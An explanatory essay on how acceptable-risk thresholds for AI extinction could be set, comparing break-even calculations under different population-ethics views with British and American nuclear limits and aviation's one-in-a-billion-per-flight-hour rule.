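# Should acceptable AI risk thresholds depend on contested views about the value of the future?

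## What a risk threshold is and where the value of the future enters

A risk threshold is a stated maximum for the probability of a harm of a given size. An activity that exceeds it must stop or become safer. Regulators have set such limits for reactors, aircraft, ships and rocket launches, and most are tiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation rule that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and a British nuclear rule that treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable.

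AI researchers and company leaders give far larger probabilities, and for a far larger harm. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0 to 70%. The survey used four wordings of the question, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists higher estimates from company leaders, with Elon Musk at about 20% and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills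 all humans within a decade at over 10%, according to *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026).

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support these figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own range is 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess. People also mean different things by "doom", including literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation and a loss of human control. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts a narrower question in May and June 2026, about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress is rapid, the median forecast was 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, it was 2% by 2100.

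These numbers are guesses about how likely the catastrophe is, not thresholds, which are decisions about how high a probability to accept. They are also hard to compare directly with the limits for aircraft and reactors, because those limits apply to an hour of flight or a year of operation, while the survey question covers the whole future course of a technology. Still, the gap is enormous, which raises the question of what the limit for AI should be.

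For most dangerous technologies, a regulator can measure the harm in deaths. Human extinction would also prevent later generations from existing. People disagree about whether that is a further loss, how large it is, and how much weight it deserves today. If the acceptable probability of extinction shrinks as the loss grows, a regulator would seem to need a position in population ethics (the study of how to value lives that may or may not come to exist) before setting a threshold.

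### How regulators arrive at a number

A threshold is of little use unless someone can show that a system meets it. The usual way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. This closely follows the definition in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), which is guidance from the British Ministry of Defence. A reactor operator, for example, might use pump failure records, the number of backup pumps and tests of the containment building to argue that the yearly chance of a fatal release stays under the limit. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written it into their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the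 AI work for arguing for safety only at the point of release, from the absence of bad behaviour in tests. An aircraft engine, they point out, is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design.

The risk of extinction from AI is also hard to measure, because there is no record of past extinctions from which to estimate a rate, as engineers can do with pump failures. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions about AI but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. In practice, AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards and serve as a proxy for a risk threshold.

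Koessler and colleagues found three methods that regulators in other industries use to set the level of a threshold. Regulators look at the risks people already accept, such as driving, copy the limits of other industries, or weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied, which has led to a fairly common limit of one in a million a year for the death of any one person. There is much less agreement about large accidents, even those that would not threaten humanity as a whole. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability varies by a factor of 100,000 across industries and countries, from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

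Copying risk thresholds from other industries works poorly for AI, because its benefits may have no parallel elsewhere and because an AI disaster, unlike a plane crash or a reactor meltdown, could end the human species. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators may have to use cost-benefit analysis instead. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, are doubtful, because this method handles deep uncertainty and hard-to-measure harms badly. Anyone who does attempt it has to take a view on how much a human life is worth and how much future generations are worth, both of which Koessler and colleagues list among the hard moral judgments in setting a threshold.

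Economists' standard measure for valuing present lives is the value of a statistical life, which is what a population will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in that population is $10 million. Because the figure is based on what living people will pay to protect themselves, it leaves out people who do not exist yet. A regulator who wants to include them has to get their value from another source.

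### The break-even risk

Weighing costs against benefits yields an obvious candidate for a threshold, the probability of catastrophe at which expected losses equal expected gains. Let p be the probability that a project ends in catastrophe. Let G be the gain if all goes well and L the loss if it does not, both relative to leaving the project alone. The expected result of going ahead is then

(1 − p) × G − p × L

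and the project is worth it for as long as this is positive. Setting the expression to zero and solving for p gives the break-even risk:

p* = G / (G + L)

When the loss L is much bigger than the gain G, the permitted probability p* is close to G/L, so a loss a thousand times larger makes p* about a thousand times smaller.

Now take a world of 8 billion people and an AI project whose success would bring a gain worth 80 million present lives, whether through new medicines or through many smaller improvements that add up to the same value. If only the living count, L is 8 billion and

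p* = 80 million / 8.08 billion ≈ 1%

This answer follows from a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter through their effects on particular people. On this view, a couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong that child, because the child never exists. The most relevant version here is a strict one that counts only people alive now, which implies that human extinction is exactly as bad as 8 billion deaths.

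On the total view, by contrast, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, so extra good lives add value. If two possible worlds are alike except that one of them has another billion happy people in the year 2200, that world is better. Extinction then costs the 8 billion and everyone who would have come after them. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom a conservative estimate of 10^16 future humans on this planet, or ten million billion. With those lives in L, and G unchanged,

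p* = 80 million / (10^16 + 8.08 billion) ≈ 8 in a billion

Counting future people lowers the permitted risk by a factor of more than a million. Häggström makes the same comparison using expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or 10 billion if Bostrom's estimate of future people is included.

The moral disagreement affects whether a risk is acceptable only when the risk falls between the two numbers. Both views make a 5% chance of extinction too high and a one-in-a-billion chance acceptable. Counting only the living doesn't always give a threshold of 1%, because that figure depends just as much on G. Someone who expects AI to bring the living a gain worth 800 million lives gets a break-even risk of about 9%, which is above the median researcher's estimate.

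Decision theorists have also never agreed on when it is sound to multiply a very small probability by a very large loss. Pascal's wager uses the same reasoning to argue that even a slim chance of infinite reward is worth any finite sacrifice. Häggström gives the 8,000 expected deaths serious weight but refuses to call a risk forbidden because of that calculation alone. This doubt is much more damaging to the figure of eight in a billion than to the figure of 1%, where neither the probability nor the number of people is extreme.

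### When the future is on both sides

The drop from 1% to eight in a billion assumes that AI could destroy humanity's long future but could do nothing to secure it. The calculation counts the value of the future in the loss but leaves the gain at 80 million lives.

Many of those who favour building advanced AI believe that it could save humanity from other threats. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and put his own at 2%. As Häggström relates it, Aaronson reasoned that plenty of other things threaten to wipe humanity out, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a risk of that size.

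The formula can accommodate this. Suppose that without AI humanity has a 90% chance of getting past the other dangers of the coming centuries, and that with successful AI the chance is 92%. To keep things simple, let those dangers fall after the lifetimes of everyone now alive. The gain is now 80 million present lives plus 2% of 10^16 future ones. The loss is 8 billion present lives plus 90% of 10^16, because a tenth of that future was likely to be lost anyway. The present lives are now too few to affect the result, and

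p* ≈ 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%

For a very large future, the break-even risk also doesn't depend on the future's exact size. If AI raises humanity's chance of survival from s to s + d, the break-even risk is d/(s + d). Replacing 10^16 lives with 10^20 doesn't change this result, because the number of lives multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels.

So a person who gives future generations full weight can accept a higher risk than a person who ignores them. In this example, a small improvement from 90% to 90.9% raises the break-even risk, p*, back to 1%, the same as when only living people count. A longer or fuller future has a similar effect. If success doubled the number of people who will ever live, the gain would be about as large as the loss, and p* would be about 50%. With no improvement at all, p* falls back to eight in a billion. The break-even risk therefore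 depends almost entirely on d, which is a guess about dangers that have not happened and a technology that does not yet exist.

A number like 2.2% has two further limits. First, the calculation compares building AI with never building it. If developers could build a safer system twenty years later that would protect humanity just as well, building now would only avoid the other dangers humanity would face during those twenty years. Second, the number applies to the total risk of building AI, not to the risk of each new model. Häggström warns that if 2% is acceptable for one new model, each company will presumably find it acceptable for the next, and the risks add up. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct, and the benefit of surviving its other dangers would not have grown 35-fold.

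### Three disputes inside one number

Discussions of "the value of the future" conflate three disagreements, and a person's position on one does not determine their position on the others.

One contested question is whether future lives count at all. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily or most heavily in decisions made now, requires that they do. Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism but has come to see it as a detour in discussions of AI. He asks why we should argue about people a million years from now if AI threatens to kill everyone alive by 2030. That is persuasive if the probability is 10 percent or more, as he believes. It is less persuasive to someone who puts it at one in a million, because in the example above that risk is well under the limit if only living people count, but more than a hundred times over the limit if the loss includes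 10^16 future lives.

People also disagree about whether welfare counts for less because it comes later. Governments and economists routinely apply a discount rate, a yearly percentage by which a future benefit or harm counts for less. At 3% a year, a benefit of $100 a century from now is worth about $5 today. Part of the usual justification is that future people may be richer, in which case an extra $100 would do less for them. Pure time preference is the part of the rate that counts welfare for less only because it comes later. At a pure time preference of 1% a year, a death in a hundred years matters about 37% as much as the same death today, however rich or poor the victim.

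Even a low rate greatly reduces the weight of a very large future population. If the 10^16 future lives arrive as 100 million births a year for 100 million years, roughly the births a stable population of 8 billion would produce, then at a pure time preference of 1% they count for as much as 10 billion people today. The loss in the one-sided example is then 18 billion lives instead of 10^16, and the break-even risk is about 0.44%. At a rate of 0.1%, it is about 0.07%. Someone who holds the total view but accepts even a modest pure time preference therefore has a break-even risk much closer to that of someone who ignores future people than to that of someone who counts them in full.

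The remaining disagreement is about what the future will be like, and much of it is a matter of prediction. Two people who agree on every moral question so far could still arrive at thresholds many orders of magnitude apart. Bostrom's 10^16 is one of his lower figures. Others assume space settlement or the copying of human minds into computers, and Häggström notes that with some of them even a 10^-30 chance of catastrophe would mean trillions of expected deaths. He thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, through some chain of accidents like the wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914, so taking such figures literally would rule out going outdoors. A pessimist could err the other way. If humanity is likely to die out soon from other causes, extinction by AI would prevent far fewer future lives. And if those lives would contain more suffering than happiness,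 their absence is no loss on the total view.

### A break-even number and a protective limit

The break-even formula adds everyone's gains and losses together, so p* doesn't depend on who benefits and who bears the risk. Suppose a factory exposes one neighbour to a 1% yearly chance of death and makes a medicine that saves five lives a year. It passes easily, because the expected loss is a hundredth of a life a year and the expected gain is five. But a rule that nobody may face more than a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death from the factory would force it to become safer or close, however many patients the medicine saved.

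A rule of this kind is a protective limit with a different moral basis. Koessler and colleagues observe that risk thresholds generally lean towards the principle of utility, which focuses on total harms and benefits, but that a regulator can build rights and fairness into them. US rules for oil and gas sites, for instance, set stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. The idea of "red lines" for AI, which no benefit would justify crossing, is related but more demanding. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces it to the laws of war, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints.

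A protective limit on AI risk can be strict even if it ignores future generations. A 5% chance of extinction is, for each living person, a 5% chance of being killed. Even spread evenly over fifty years, that risk would be about 0.1% a year, ten times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable for a member of the public. That limit concerns individual risk, the yearly chance that one exposed person dies. Many regulators also limit societal risk, the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least a given number of people, and some of them tighten the limit faster than the death toll rises. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the Dutch nuclear rule, which makes the permitted probability a hundred times lower for ten times as many deaths. The rule wasn't written with extinction in mind, but extended to 8 billion deaths it would permit a yearly chance of about 1.6 in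 10^23, far stricter than any limit derived above from Bostrom's 10^16 future lives.

A protective limit may not keep the value of the future out altogether. British guidance is often read as saying that benefits do not matter once a risk is above the unacceptable level. Koessler and colleagues think this applies when a regulator uses the limit, but that benefits should always count when the regulator sets it. On their reading, someone who believes that AI would safeguard a vast future could argue for a looser limit at that stage. Someone who sees the limit as a right would reply that a person's protection should not depend on what others, including people not yet born, stand to gain.

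If it is a right, then people can presumably waive it, so consent matters. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who pointed out that informed consent does not carry over well from medicine to large engineering projects. If everyone has a veto, no such project will ever go ahead, but with anything less, some people will bear a risk they never agreed to. Häggström would settle for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but he sees nothing like that at present.

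A limit that protects living people can also be too weak if future people count. Suppose AI had a one in ten million chance of causing extinction each year. The risk to each living person would be a tenth of the level British regulators call broadly acceptable, so people alive today would have little reason to object. But it would still be more than ten times the one-sided break-even risk of eight in a billion. A regulator who gave full weight to future lives, and doubted that AI would make those lives any safer, would have to reject that risk.

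## Nuclear power: British and American limits on the risk of death

Britain's nuclear limits began with a planning inquiry in the 1980s, in which Sir Frank Layfield examined the case for Sizewell B, a proposed reactor on the Suffolk coast. He concluded that the public had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety, and recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. Many experts thought such numbers were too uncertain for the public to grasp, and some expected that discussing them would only provoke objections. According to Hansard (1988), the record of parliamentary debates, HSE nevertheless released its response on 4 February 1988.

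HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992, after a further inquiry into a reactor at Hinkley Point. The document distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect it to fall further where possible. HSE set out the risks and the limits, but said that Parliament and the public should weigh them against the benefits of nuclear power.

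### Three bands of risk

HSE divides risks into three bands. In the top band a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity must change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the middle band a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. In the bottom band a risk is broadly acceptable, and the regulator does not usually require further reductions. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme from nuclear power to workplace hazards in general. It explained that the top band rests mainly on equity, the idea that every individual has an unconditional right to some level of protection, while comparing costs and benefits matters most in the lower bands, so the upper limit is protective and the rules below it are closer to a break-even calculation.

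HSE based the numbers on risks people already ran. For workers, it put the boundary of the top band at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, because that was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. For the public it chose 1 in 10,000, reasoning that workers know about the risk and have some choice, while neighbours of a plant have no choice and include people especially vulnerable to radiation. This figure also happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. For new nuclear stations HSE added a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000, partly because designers could achieve it.

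The boundary of the bottom band is one in a million a year for everyone, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home. HSE pointed out that a person's yearly risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100, so an extra one in a million adds very little. It added that activities with risks this small often save more lives than they take. Electricity, for example, kills a few people each year but also runs life-support machines.

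HSE based its limit for accidents with many victims on a political decision. It had studied the oil, gas and chemical installations on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where safety improvements brought the estimated chance of a major accident down to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. In 2001 HSE turned this judgment into a general criterion for a single industrial site, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The number of deaths is less settled than this suggests, because a government advisory committee on dangerous goods had earlier applied the same frequency, also derived from Canvey, to 500 deaths.

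### As low as reasonably practicable

Operators must do more than meet the limit. British law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually express as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a £1.5 million filter would prevent half a death from cancer, on average, over the remaining life of a power station. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million and doubled that for cancer, so preventing half a cancer death is worth £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the filter. Under ALARP the operator has to fit it, regardless of whether the company can afford it, unless a cost of one and a half times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate, which would be hard to argue for a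 risk close to the limit.

HSE described "gross" disproportion as a multiplier on the value of the safety benefit that grows as the risk approaches the limit, but neither the courts nor the regulator ever fixed its size. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors of hazardous industries, still requires the disproportion to be gross without defining the word. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* requires operators of major chemical sites in the top risk band to reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost".

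Because of ALARP, the British system does not depend on its thresholds alone. A plant that exposes a neighbour to a 1 in 20,000 risk of death each year meets the limit, but the operator may still be breaking the law if it could cheaply reduce the risk further.

### How a safety case meets the numbers

A nuclear operator has to show all this in a safety case. Engineers first list everything that could go wrong and trace each chain of failures to its end, a method called probabilistic safety analysis. In a simplified example from HSE, the pumps that feed water to a reactor's boilers might fail once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut down automatically, but the shutdown system might fail once in 100,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10 million a year, which the assessor would regard as remote enough.

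Next the assessor might ask what happens if the reactor does shut down but the emergency pumps fail to remove the remaining heat. If that chain of events is too likely, the operator will probably have to install a second set of pumps. Both sets could lose electrical power at once, so the assessor may want one to run on steam. The engineers repeat this for thousands of chains and add up the results.

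The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British nuclear sites, compares such totals with two levels. A plant above the "basic safety level" poses an unacceptable risk, and inspectors stop looking for improvements once a plant is below the "regulatory focus level". The ONR figures below come from the consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) and include deaths that occur years after an accident.

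| Harm | Unacceptable above (per year) | Regulator seldom asks for more below (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of a member of the public (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of any one person from a nuclear accident (ONR) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 50 or more deaths from one industrial site (HSE) | 1 in 5,000 | no figure |
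| 100 or more deaths from one nuclear site (ONR) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The safety report for a British version of the EPR, a French reactor design, compares the reactor's calculated risks with the targets set by the regulator, ONR. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results* treats this comparison as only one part of the argument that risks are ALARP. ONR allows an old plant whose risk is above the upper level to keep running if the operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce it later.

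Regulators also distrust the precision of their own figures. HSE warned against taking a calculated risk of one in a million literally, and said it meant only that the event was about a hundred times less likely than dying in a car accident that year. HSE was especially cautious about software, because complicated programs can contain design faults that no practical amount of testing will find. In 1992 it would assume no better than one failure in 10,000 attempts for a computer-based safety system, so reactors also needed a simpler, hardwired backup.

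This method limits the risk from each plant but not the total risk from all plants, a gap that matters for AI. In 1988 HSE proposed limiting Britain's whole programme of modern reactors to one accident in 10,000 years that killed perhaps 100 to 1,000 people. By 1992 it had kept a limit for each plant but stopped trying to specify how many reactors the country could tolerate, because nobody knew the risks of future designs and companies would propose stations one at a time. Twenty plants that each just meet the limit carry about twenty times the risk of one, and Häggström fears the same accumulation from successive AI models.

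### The American safety goals

In a 1986 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed safety goals that compared nuclear risk with the other risks people face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Americans had roughly a 5 in 10,000 yearly chance of dying in an accident and a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer, so the goals come to about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year. The British figure of one in a million falls between the two.

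The NRC reasoned that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the lives of its neighbours. It also wanted the risk to society to be comparable to or lower than that of other practical ways of generating electricity. These are goals for the regulator, and a plant does not automatically lose its licence for missing one.

Estimating deaths requires modelling the wind, the evacuation and where people live, so NRC staff came to rely on two proxies that are easier to calculate: damage to the reactor core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactivity no more than once in 100,000. Capability thresholds for AI are also proxies, but the NRC's engineers had models that linked core damage to a number of deaths, and AI developers have no comparable model linking a test score to a probability of extinction.

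### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Both countries have recently reconsidered how much effort to put into reducing small nuclear risks. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. He also told the commission to reconsider ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), the American counterpart of ALARP, and called for final rules within 18 months. In January 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, ended the use of ALARA within his department, which runs nuclear laboratories and oversees some test reactors.

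The dispute over the model is scientific, but it could greatly change the estimated death toll of an accident. HSE used the same assumption in 1992. It estimated that if 100,000 people each received one extra millisievert, about half of what an average Briton receives from natural sources in a year, five would eventually die as a result. Most of the expected victims of a serious reactor accident are likewise a small fraction of a large population exposed to low doses. If low doses are harmless, the estimate would no longer include most of those deaths, and a plant that failed a societal limit could pass it without any change in its design or in how anyone values a life.

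In Britain, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a government review led by the economist John Fingleton, concluded in November 2025 that the system was too cautious and that its costs were out of proportion to the safety gained. The taskforce wanted clearer guidance on which risks are tolerable and when further spending is disproportionate. The government accepted its recommendations in principle within days.

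ONR's 2026 draft moves in the same direction. Earlier ONR guidance called the lower of its two levels a "basic safety objective", which sounds like a goal for operators. The draft renames it the regulatory focus level, and ONR tells inspectors that the new levels "should not be viewed as targets or objectives". The values of the levels for accidents are unchanged. In June 2025, HSE was also reviewing its ALARP guidelines but had no plans to change the principles of its tolerability framework. The British changes therefore mostly affect how strongly a regulator pushes for further reductions once a risk is low.

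### Future generations and discounting

These documents treat future people as possible victims of radiation. One of ONR's fundamental principles requires operators to protect people "present and future", and ONR asks them to store or dispose of radioactive waste without placing an undue burden on later generations. In 1992 HSE wrote that the nuclear industry had aimed from its earliest days to protect people in the foreseeable future at least as well as people today. It also reported that regulators had considered it inappropriate to discount the costs to health of harms that might occur hundreds or thousands of years later.

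HSE was willing to discount future deaths over shorter periods. At 3 to 4% a year, preventing a death 20 years from now is worth about half as much as preventing one today. HSE found this reasonable for radiation mainly because the deaths take fewer years of life, rather than because they come later. Someone who dies of a radiation-induced cancer loses about 15 years of life on average, compared with about 35 for someone who dies in an accident.

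By 2001 HSE was following the Treasury's discount rate of 6%, while raising the value of safety by 4% a year because people pay more for safety as they grow richer. Together, these rates give preventing a death a century from now about 15% of the weight of preventing one today. HSE added that the method might need rethinking when costs or benefits lie far in the future. The discount rate affects whether a filter is worth buying, but it was not used to set the limits of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The NRC's two health goals do not involve discounting or future generations.

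These rules do not imply a view on the value of humanity's future, because a regulator can believe both that future people deserve equal protection and that it makes no moral difference whether they ever exist. The British principles protect someone born in 2300 whom a leaking waste store could harm. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be born in 2300, and a duty to shield people from radiation does not settle whether that would be a loss.

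### Extending the British criterion to extinction

The British criterion for large accidents can be extended to 8 billion deaths, but this requires a rule for how quickly the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. Engineers draw such a rule as a line on a graph that shows, for each number of deaths, the highest permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people.

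On a proportional line, ten times as many deaths must be ten times less frequent. The advisory committee on dangerous goods drew its line this way, which HSE described as making no special adjustment for aversion to large death tolls. On a steeper line, like that of the Dutch rule, the frequency falls with the square of the deaths. Eight billion deaths are 160 million times as many as 50, and the two lines therefore give

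(1/5,000) / 160 million ≈ 1.25 in a trillion a year

(1/5,000) / (160 million)^2 ≈ 8 in 10^21 a year

The limit depends much less on where the line starts than on how steep it is. If the line starts at 500 deaths instead of 50, the proportional limit rises to about 12 in a trillion. If it starts at ONR's level, a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of 100 deaths, the limit falls to about one in 8 trillion. Switching from the proportional line to the steeper one makes the limit 160 million times stricter.

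Neither calculation gives any value to future people, yet even the looser limit, 1.25 in a trillion a year, is extremely strict. At that rate, it would take about 6,400 years to accumulate a risk of eight in a billion, the break-even risk in the one-sided example that counted 10^16 future lives. Adding those lives to the death toll on the proportional line would tighten the limit further, to about 1 in 10^18 a year. But the usual estimates of extinction risk from AI are so far above both limits that choosing between them would not change a decision.

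The limits on individual risk would allow a much higher chance of killing everyone. If each person's yearly risk of death can be no higher than 1 in 10,000, then a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone just passes. The American goal for prompt deaths would allow about 5 in 10 million, because it also limits the risk to one person, regardless of how many others would die at the same moment. Much of the extended British criterion's strictness therefore comes from the decision to tighten the limit as the death toll grows.

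### Why the extension may not hold

The proportional line allows the same expected loss at every scale. A 1 in 5,000 chance per year of fifty deaths is an expected loss of a hundredth of a life a year, and so is a 1.25 in a trillion chance of 8 billion deaths. A break-even calculation would produce this limit only if the activity were worth about a hundredth of a life a year. That is far too low for a technology that might cure major diseases, and the project worth 80 million lives in the earlier example would hardly ever meet the limit.

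HSE never intended the criterion for such a case. The benefits it had in mind were jobs, cheaper production, convenience, and services such as electricity and water. It aimed the criterion particularly at hazards that society has some choice about accepting, such as a chemical works that continues to operate next to a housing estate. HSE also cautioned that the figure might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so the figure can hardly settle what risk of human extinction is acceptable.

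HSE also argued that society tolerates a higher chance of disaster when it has little choice about the hazard, and may reasonably demand a lower one for nuclear power, where it has some choice. Its example was the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding. London cannot avoid tides, and the barrier's designers worked to a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for a tide that would overtop it. Whether AI is more like the tide or nuclear power depends on whether governments could delay it, and on what would happen to humanity in the meantime.

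Both sides of that argument could cite HSE. In 1992 it wrote that people would probably not willingly accept a major nuclear accident that was certain to happen for any benefit, however large, "unless the benefit took the form of avoiding some even greater misfortune". Someone who expects AI to save humanity from other threats could appeal to that exception. In 2001 HSE wrote that society rejects some hazards because their consequences, however unlikely, are too extreme, which could support an objection to any gamble with extinction.

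Showing that a system met a limit of one in a trillion would also be very hard. Multiplying failure rates along a chain can give a number that small, but HSE would not take even one in a million literally. For the worst reactor accidents, ONR asks for more than a low calculated frequency. The operator must show that the accident is physically impossible, or that several layers of protection make it extremely unlikely with a high degree of confidence. An AI developer held to the extended British criterion would need a similar argument, and the limit would amount to a ban if the developer didn't have one.

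## Aviation: one in a billion per flight hour

Aircraft manufacturers routinely work to a limit that looks almost as strict as those trillionths, but it applies to each hour of flight. In the United States and Europe, a failure that would stop an airliner from flying on and landing safely must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as a probability on the order of one in a billion (10^-9) or less per flight hour. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, any one failure exactly at the limit has about a 3 in a million chance of happening each year.

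The current American wording comes from *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The numbers are in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), legally non-binding guidance that accompanies the rule. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, a set of standards from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, contains an almost identical requirement. All three sort failures by the severity of their effects and permit lower probabilities for more severe ones.

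| Category | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The scale stops at two deaths, so a fault that would kill 2 people faces the same limit as one that would kill 500. The British and Dutch limits for large accidents, by contrast, get stricter as the death toll rises. The aviation scale therefore doesn't directly show what limit to set for a disaster that kills billions.

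The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It accidentally dropped this requirement from its general rule in 1970, but manufacturers kept following it, and the 2024 rule restored it. A calculated probability of one in a billion doesn't satisfy the FAA if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

### Where the number came from

British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. They started from a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or about one per 10 million hours. The regulators wanted a new design to do no worse.

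To check that target directly, engineers would have had to add up the risks from every system on the aircraft, which turned out to be impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

(1 in a million) × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

None of the three inputs is precise. The Flight Safety Foundation, citing Boeing's data, puts the fatal accident rate for commercial jets at more than 35 per million departures in 1959 and less than five in 1969. If flights lasted two hours on average, the rate per million hours was about 18 in 1959 and less than 2.5 in 1969. One per million was therefore the right order of magnitude by the late 1960s, but too low for earlier years.

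The share of a tenth was a rough estimate, and it depends on how investigators assign blame. If an instrument fails and the pilots then react badly, investigators could blame either the instrument or the pilots. The permitted probability is proportional to this share, so a true share of a fifth would have doubled it.

The figure of 100 is the weakest of the three, and EASA says it was an arbitrary assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause one serious accident per million hours, as many as all causes together in the original estimate. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because of service experience rather than this arithmetic. Aircraft designed to those values, with backup systems and engineering judgment as well, have proved acceptably safe.

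The derivation doesn't put a value on a life or on the future. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found that regulators in safety-critical industries commonly set acceptable risk by weighing a technology's advantages against its harms. For the one-in-a-billion limit, any weighing was implicit. People were already flying at the old accident rate, and the regulators took the portion caused by aircraft systems as their ceiling. Someone who holds the total view and someone who counts only the living could both have accepted the result, since both would have started from the same accident record. The FAA did assess the costs and benefits of its 2024 rule, but its summary relies mostly on the savings from matching European requirements that manufacturers already had to meet.

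### A year of world flying

Airlines operate nearly 40 million flights a year, according to IATA (2026), their trade association. If flights average two and a half hours, that makes about 100 million flight hours. If every aircraft had one particular fault exactly at the limit, that fault would cause a catastrophe about once in ten years, and a hundred such faults would cause about ten a year.

IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025 from all causes, including weather and human error. If system failures still cause about a tenth of accidents, they now account for roughly one fatal accident a year or fewer, so real aircraft do much better than the limits require. The FAA says these limits are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

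The limit for all systems together, one serious accident per 10 million flight hours, can also be compared with the nuclear limits. At that rate, a passenger who flies ten hours a year would face at most a one in a million yearly risk of death from system failures, the level that British regulators call broadly acceptable.

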